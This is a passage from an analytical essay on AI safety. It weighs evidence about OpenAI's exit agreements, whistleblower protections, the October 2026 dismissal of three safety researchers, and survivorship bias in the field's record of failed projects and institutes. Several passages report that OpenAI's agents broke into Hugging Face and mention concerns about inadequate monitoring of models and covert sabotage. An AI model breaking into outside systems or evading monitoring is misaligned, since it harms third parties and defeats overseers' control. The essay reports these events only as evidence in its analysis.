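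Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back and that the clause should not have been in any of its documents. He called himself "genuinely embarrassed" and wrote, "I did not know this was happening, and I should have." Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He therefore had the opportunity to know about the clause, but he may not have read it, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare.

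On 23 May OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Altman's point that OpenAI never used the clause is a limited defence, because a threat of that size could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

The agreements affect how to read almost everything OpenAI's former staff said, or did not say, before that date. A satisfied employee and an angry one who had signed would both have kept quiet, so their silence is no evidence about the company. Even after the release, outsiders cannot tell which former employees are still bound by a mutual agreement.

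### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They asked AI companies to make four promises:

1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away money people have earned;
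2. to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. The fourth promise is the hardest for a company to accept. Details of a model's design can be both a safety concern and a valuable secret, and an employee who has lost an argument about a product may sincerely believe that the other channels have failed. The signers tried to limit this problem by making publication a last resort and asking for an independent organisation that staff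 could go to first. Without one, an employee must either trust the managers she is worried about or go to the press.

### Whistleblower protection in 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of AI developers whose job is to manage the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

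The law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53's list of people an employee can safely tell does not include outside research groups, so someone who takes the same concern to METR cannot rely on this part of the law, even if METR understands the danger better than a government lawyer would. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it may not protect an employee worried about a danger that breaches no rule. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025 would cover reports of substantial dangers from AI even if nobody had broken a law.

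### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct.

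Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered the accusations they had heard:

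- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies in his dealings with METR, at a time when the company was still writing those policies.
- Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models "monitorable", which includes keeping their written reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of bad intentions. He had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and had kept his managers informed.
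- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that they could not respond because OpenAI had never raised this with them.

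OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also praised their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

More details came out later that month. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones. It had found disappearing messages switched on in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*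 (2026). The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### What both accounts leave open

The two sides agree on the dismissals, the jobs the three held and the value of their work, but on little else. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the reasons Korbak and Wang say it gave them. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company cited the executive's email.

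One disagreement is over the rules. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies", according to ABC News, while the researchers described policies that were still developing. Dated copies of the policies, and any instructions to Korbak about METR, would show who is right. The researchers wrote that they had acted within the company's "norms", but people can follow an office's norms and still break its written rules. If OpenAI had tolerated informal contact with outside experts for years and then begun enforcing a stricter rule, both accounts could be largely true.

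Other evidence would help check the individual accusations. IT requests and the executive's inbox would show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed and how quickly she reported her mistake. Balesni's managers, and the board members and senior executives he says he discussed his work with, could confirm what he told them.

The Signal messages are harder to assess because some may no longer exist. Switching on disappearing messages is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because people who work on security often do it by default. Using the setting might still have broken a rule about keeping work messages, whatever they contained. It may also have deleted chats that would clear the researchers. Greenblatt could testify about what he received, but he would hardly be a neutral witness.

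Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The most helpful evidence would be how the company treated employees who shared similar information for other reasons, such as impressing a business partner or recruiting a friend. If those employees were warned rather than dismissed, Balesni's explanation becomes much more likely.

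In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Both had worked on the Superalignment team's first paper, and Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had shown three outside researchers a planning document on safety after checking it for sensitive details, and that this was normal at OpenAI. His defence closely resembles Balesni's. We would see two cases like these at a company that used secrecy rules to remove inconvenient safety staff, but also at one with strict rules whose safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other employees do, so the earlier case does little to show which explanation is right.

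OpenAI also had reason to worry about leaks unrelated to these three. Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. After that arrest, OpenAI might have punished any security lapse severely.

The researchers' main fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see, has only partly come true. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its safety work from inside. That counts against the idea that OpenAI dismissed Korbak to get rid of METR, although the publicity may have made METR harder to drop. But many safety researchers complained that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI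 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but still welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good partners.

So far the researchers' account deserves somewhat more weight than OpenAI's because it is more specific. They sent it to people who could check it against the company's records, and it includes an awkward admission about the email. But the researchers have not seen everything OpenAI found, and nobody outside the company can judge whether the further breach OpenAI mentions is serious. An outside investigator with access to the policies, the surviving messages and all three researchers could judge that, but OpenAI would have to publish more of the result than it did with WilmerHale's report.

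On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Acting on their own, the members cannot force a company to answer, and a promise from Altman would be another voluntary commitment.

The lawmakers also raised a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Finding out what happened to those two employees would help test OpenAI's claim that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

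### People who stayed, left quietly or disagreed

People with a complaint have more reason to speak than people without one, so the public hears too much from the angriest former employees and too little from everyone else. Those who stay may be content, or may be worried but think they can do more good inside. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition calling for slower development at the frontier, so staying does not mean approving of everything the company does.

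Some who left OpenAI defended it. When Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence in its future (Fortune, 2024). This is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour because he owned a large stake and had accused Altman of a pattern of lying six months earlier. The exit agreements, which were still secret and in force, also made praise much safer than criticism, though they did not require praise.

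John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more credible account in the company's favour. He took over Leike's responsibilities for alignment and then left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote on X that lack of support was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in alignment research. By then OpenAI had released its former staff from most of the agreements, and Schulman's new employer had nothing to gain from his praise of a rival. He may still have wanted to stay on good terms with old colleagues.

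Schulman was describing the months after the Superalignment team closed, so his statement does not refute Leike's. Executives may have become more generous after the bad publicity, or Schulman may have found it easier to get what he asked for. But anyone who counts Leike's departure as evidence against OpenAI should also count Schulman's account, because he held much the same job, went to the same competitor and gave the opposite report.

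### When the insider is also the official source

Karnofsky led the work on the new policy, which dropped Anthropic's pause commitment. His personal account of the change and the company's announcement are therefore largely the same testimony, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the explanation.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether competition was the main reason for the change, and a credible account from one informed person has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent witnesses would raise the odds to 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or a 90 percent probability. One witness who speaks twice, first for the company and then for himself, would raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

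The missing evidence is an account from someone who worked on the policy, opposed the change and no longer depends on Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, is closer to an independent witness. He wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Coxon was criticising the race as a whole, not explaining the February policy change, but he supports Karnofsky's account of a company whose decisions depend heavily on what its competitors do. Coxon left partly because of this dependence, which Karnofsky treats as a reason not to promise a pause.

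## Survivorship bias and the record the field learns from

Newspapers reported Coxon's resignation, but a small research group can close without anyone outside it noticing. People in AI safety therefore learn from a record that overrepresents the failures of well-known teams relative to those of small, risky projects.

### How missing failures flatter risky projects

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, applied much the same reasoning as Wald to companies. People form their ideas about good management from the companies that still exist. Risky practices tend to end very well or very badly. Once the companies that did very badly have closed, observers see mostly the good results, so a risky practice can look helpful even if it makes no difference on average. Denrell says the same of concentrating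 a company's resources and of acting on poor information.

In an invented example, 100 bold safety projects and 100 cautious ones start in the same year. Each bold project has a 20% chance of scoring 10, and each cautious one has a 90% chance of scoring 4. The rest vanish and score 0.

| | Started | Survived | Average among survivors | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
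| Cautious | 100 | 90 | 4 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

The cautious projects did better on average, and the bold ones would do better only if more than 36 percent of them survived. But the best 20 of the 110 survivors were all bold, so someone who studies only the survivors may advise new projects to be bold.

The average may be the wrong measure. If the field needs one breakthrough that no number of small improvements could replace, a funder could reasonably prefer the bold projects. The funder would still need to know that four out of five of them vanish, a fact that a record of only the survivors would omit. A score of 0 may also be too high for failures. If each vanished bold project does one point of damage, for example by using up scarce researchers' time, the bold average falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

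Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", because a persuasive founder with a bad idea wastes more of other people's money. In an online discussion among effective altruists, whose movement funds much of AI safety, one person said that most founders of ambitious projects seemed to be doing well, and gave Sam Bankman-Fried as the first example. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

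More data would not fully solve the problem. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turns out. This may affect how people judge what OpenAI's directors did in 2023, since the secrecy that now looks like poor handling might look like discipline if they had won.

### How news coverage exaggerates closures

Dissolved teams at famous companies have the opposite problem. Suppose that 20 companies each have a safety team and five of them dissolve it. All five closures make the news, but only one of the 15 surviving teams does. Someone who relies on the news would hear about six teams, five of them dissolved, and calculate a failure rate of 83 percent (5 / 6), when the true rate is 25 percent (5 / 20).

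The error has the same form as Bayes' rule. The true odds of dissolution are 5 to 15, or 1 to 3, and a dissolved team is 15 times as likely to make the news as a surviving one:

visible odds = true odds × coverage ratio = 1/3 × 15 = 5

A reader can't estimate the true rate from headlines without knowing the coverage ratio, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

*Have we already lost?* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, gives some reason to think the headlines mislead. Chan observed that most of the company safety teams and government institutes he had counted on in 2024 still existed, and that many had grown. He gave no figures, and he wrote before OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team in July 2026.

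The records of company teams and small independent groups are distorted in different ways. Reporters covered the end of Superalignment within days, whereas outsiders know why Coordinal Research stopped mainly because its founder wrote a post-mortem. Company teams could therefore look more fragile than independent groups even if they last longer.

### A history with three closures

A dataset posted online in 2026 attempts to record the whole field's history. It lists 129 actors, most of them organisations, and 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, papers and grants. Only three events are closures and 11 are changes of focus. Those 14 events involve ten organisations, including MIRI, which changed focus three times. The organisations that closed are the Future of Humanity Institute, Superalignment and the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that ended when the FTX exchange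 collapsed.

Three of the 129 actors, about 2 percent, closed in two decades, while 58 percent of the public bodies in one study that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed ended within 23 years. Part of the difference may be real, because many safety groups are too young to have had much chance to fail (24 were founded in 2024 alone) and the money available to them has grown.

Poor recording probably explains more of the low count. The three recorded closures do not include OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, although Fortune reported its end in October 2024, the same year OpenAI closed Superalignment. Google's council, Mission Alignment, Elverlin's start-up and Coordinal are also missing. Adding these five would raise the total from three to eight, though the compiler may have considered some of them too small or outside the subject.

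The compiler warns that the number of events listed reflects how much people recorded, not how much happened, and that the search covered recent years in far more detail than early ones. The method also favoured foundings, since the compiler found new organisations through an existing analysis of the field's growth but names no similar source for closures.

Ecologists have a way to estimate what a count has missed. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two lists of closures. The dataset has three, and a second list made up of Superalignment, the Future of Humanity Institute and the five missing cases has seven. Two are on both lists:

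estimated total = (3 × 7) / 2 = 10.5

This figure is very rough and probably too low. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a closure more likely to be on the other, but famous closures tend to be on both.

A lack of recent events can also mean that a method succeeded. The dataset has no event after 2017 for reward modelling, which teaches AI systems to predict people's preferences. But in a keyword search, the number of papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because developers had made them a standard part of training language models. The compiler admits that keyword counts are noisy, but the growth is far too large for reward modelling to have died out.

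### What companies and researchers do not publish

Companies remove some evidence before outsiders can see it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances rather than quality. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on work they may not be able to publish. If so, some of the evidence is missing because the research was never done.

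OpenAI's economists had a similar dispute. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report citing four people who said the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One of the two who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. AGI Readiness's economists had moved under the company's chief economist in 2024, which looked like a clear case of absorption. If the four sources are right, economists at OpenAI could still study the economic effects of AI but had less freedom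 to report what they found.

Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) cites a Financial Times report of stricter vetting of papers, for which the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (Sherwood News) reports that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, but also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If DeepMind had cared only about looking better than its rival, it would have published the work on OpenAI's weaknesses. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research,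 and its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders did come out in 2025, but they concerned a research tool and did little to make a product look bad.

Researchers also choose not to publish some results. Suppose 20 groups test a worthless method, each with a 5 percent chance of a misleading positive result. On average, one group will get such a result. If only that group publishes, everyone else sees one success and no failures.

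Fear of blame gives people another reason to keep quiet. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations handle mistakes, asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. Most answered 2 to 5 percent, but said their organisations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes her conclusion that many failures therefore go unreported. A web developer who had studied machine learning for a year, hoping to move into AI safety, applied to several groups and got no job offer. The developer wrote online about being tempted not to mention this, in case it made another failure more likely.

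*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of current research, says the field has no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why".

Because of the gap that the *Shallow review* describes, a researcher may spend a year on an idea that another group has already abandoned. Company secrecy makes this worse. One reader of Chan's posts pointed out that the big companies publish late or not at all, so an outsider who finds something important cannot tell whether it is new.

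Funders could fill part of the gap, since they see applications and progress reports from projects that never publish anything. But the 2026 dataset, which lists 79 grants worth about $764 million, has no separate field for the recipient, so nobody can use it to check how many recipients survived. Funders have a good reason not to name failed grantees, who may need to raise money again, but they could still publish totals. Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, has reportedly done so. It estimated that of every five of its charities, two were among the most cost-effective in their fields, two were small or had unclear results, and one closed within two years.

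Grantees also have little to gain by criticising how a large funder chose its projects, because they have few other places to apply. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

Better records would help only if people learned from them. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested whether organisations do this by studying rocket launches, where failure is hard to hide. The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they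 had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. A few months later the same fault destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. Desai advises organisations to study near misses instead of waiting for a disaster (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). OpenAI may have missed a similar chance, if two employees did warn executives about poor monitoring months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

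*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* gives a reason to doubt the statistics in many studies, including Madsen and Desai's, that predict the outcome of each attempt from the running totals of past successes and failures. Suppose each attempt in a long series has a 1 percent chance of failing, so that nobody learns anything. If the attempts are grouped by the number of failures so far, each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends with a failure. Within a group, the failure always comes when the total of past successes is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. Because the real risk never changes, the calculation has to offset this by making past failures seem to reduce the risk, which looks like learning from failure.

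In simulations with no learning, this method regularly produced strong evidence of learning. The researchers then applied a safer method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants and found no direct evidence that hospitals improved after a patient's early death. They stress that this does not refute the earlier studies, which vary in their details. Madsen and Desai, for instance, allowed for knowledge fading over time.

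Survivorship is also a problem for any study like this, because an organisation that gives up after a failed launch has no later launches to count. If the weakest organisations are the most likely to give up, those that continue will seem to have learned from failing even if they were better all along.

Even if Madsen and Desai are right, AI safety teams have fewer chances to learn than rocket makers. After a failed launch, a rocket maker can try again with much the same staff, and everyone can see whether the next rocket reaches orbit. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it reassigned the members, and no second team found out whether a guaranteed supply of chips would have helped.

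### Chan's review of the plans of 2024

Some people do check their old plans against events. Chan had helped write an early proposal for policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and in early 2026 he reviewed the plan for safe AI as he had understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Use voluntary if-then commitments to buy time.
2. Build AI systems that can do useful research, and align or control them well enough to use them for it.
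3. Turn the systems' work into technical and political solutions.

Chan thought people had put the least effort into the third step.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* concluded that voluntary commitments were unlikely to hold. Most companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had since weakened its own. AI was also advancing so fast that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 could not be ruled out, and the American government openly opposed "AI safety". Ambitious research, including attempts to understand models' inner workings thoroughly, had not "paid off in a massive way". The piece was more hopeful about simple, practical alignment methods, which had kept working on more capable models than some people had expected.

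The review is valuable because Chan was criticising a plan he had helped to promote, and he admitted to having been naive about policy. But he wrote it very quickly and with two years of hindsight on the 2024 plan. One reader replied that it had been the plan of one circle of researchers, and that others had worked to keep different plans going. Requiring massive benefits within two years is also a very demanding test. Funders who applied it everywhere would tend to drop steady projects that score 4 and keep searching for one that scores 10.

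Readers argued most about Anthropic. Chan estimated that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and wrote that the AI safety community no longer had a real independent existence. One reader called this an exaggeration because many other safety organisations exist. Another suggested that Chan might mean that groups without close ties to a leading company have little influence. A third found that plausible for technical work, where outsiders lack access to the best models, but false for policy and public opinion. Nobody offered a headcount, and the disagreement was not resolved.

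Another of Chan's reasons for optimism was that Anthropic's models had become competitive with OpenAI's. Denrell's argument applies here because Anthropic is a survivor. OpenAI also began with a mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and many safety researchers now see it as a warning. Anthropic shows that a company with a safety mission can reach the frontier, but we can't tell from one success how often such companies get there or keep to the mission afterwards.

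Chan's optimism also soon needed revising. He wrote that models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting and that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a developer's work. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They did not sabotage OpenAI's own research, so Chan's statement may still be correct, but it is less reassuring than it was. The people who replied to him were also still following the field. Those who had left after a failed project were less likely to reply, though they might have known the most about why it failed.

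### Superalignment and Google DeepMind

Comparing an effort that ended with a similar one that lasted can reduce survivorship bias. Google DeepMind is a natural match for Superalignment, since it also had alignment researchers inside a leading AI company under commercial pressure. At OpenAI, the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024, by Kokotajlo's count in Fortune. But DeepMind's interpretability team could give up its main tool in 2025 and continue.

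Several differences between OpenAI and DeepMind could explain equally well why DeepMind's safety team lasted longer, so the comparison doesn't establish that a team lasts longer if its company avoids grand promises. DeepMind had not publicly pledged a fifth of its compute or set a four-year deadline, as OpenAI had. But Superalignment's most influential leader had also joined a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for much of its compute, while Google had its own chips and large profits.

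The evidence is also uneven across companies. Outsiders know roughly how many safety staff OpenAI lost because a former employee counted them. For DeepMind, Nolan reports only on research and engineering staff overall. The company hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. These figures don't show whether safety researchers were more or less likely to leave than their colleagues.

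DeepMind's safety work has also become a less clear example of survival. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, said he would hand over daily control of the company. That month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. It is unclear whether the team included any alignment researchers. Still, DeepMind would have been the stable case in a comparison made in 2025, but a year later that would have been much less certain.

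### The American and British safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up government AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Observers could easily count only the American institute as having ended, because President Trump's administration was hostile to much of his predecessor's AI policy.

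Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, but both institutes continued to exist. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was head of safety at the American centre. The institutes ended only if a change of name counts as an ending, so a useful comparison has to look at what they can do rather than whether they survived.

The British institute has had much more money than the American one. The 2026 dataset lists its budget as about £50 million a year (roughly $62 million), compared with $10 million for the American institute in 2024. In April 2026 the British institute reported that two new models were the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Its larger budget might explain work like this better than its name or official purpose.

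Politics and geography also confound the comparison. The United States elected a president who opposed the previous approach, while Britain's new government in 2024 kept the institute it inherited. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the American institute is closer to the companies and their lobbyists. Two countries are too few to separate these influences from the effect of money.

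Canada and Australia have since funded their own institutes, with budgets covering five and four years respectively. Once several of these countries have changed governments, researchers could compare how much money, staff and access to unreleased models each institute kept. They would need to record these details for every institute now, so that the comparison includes any that later close.
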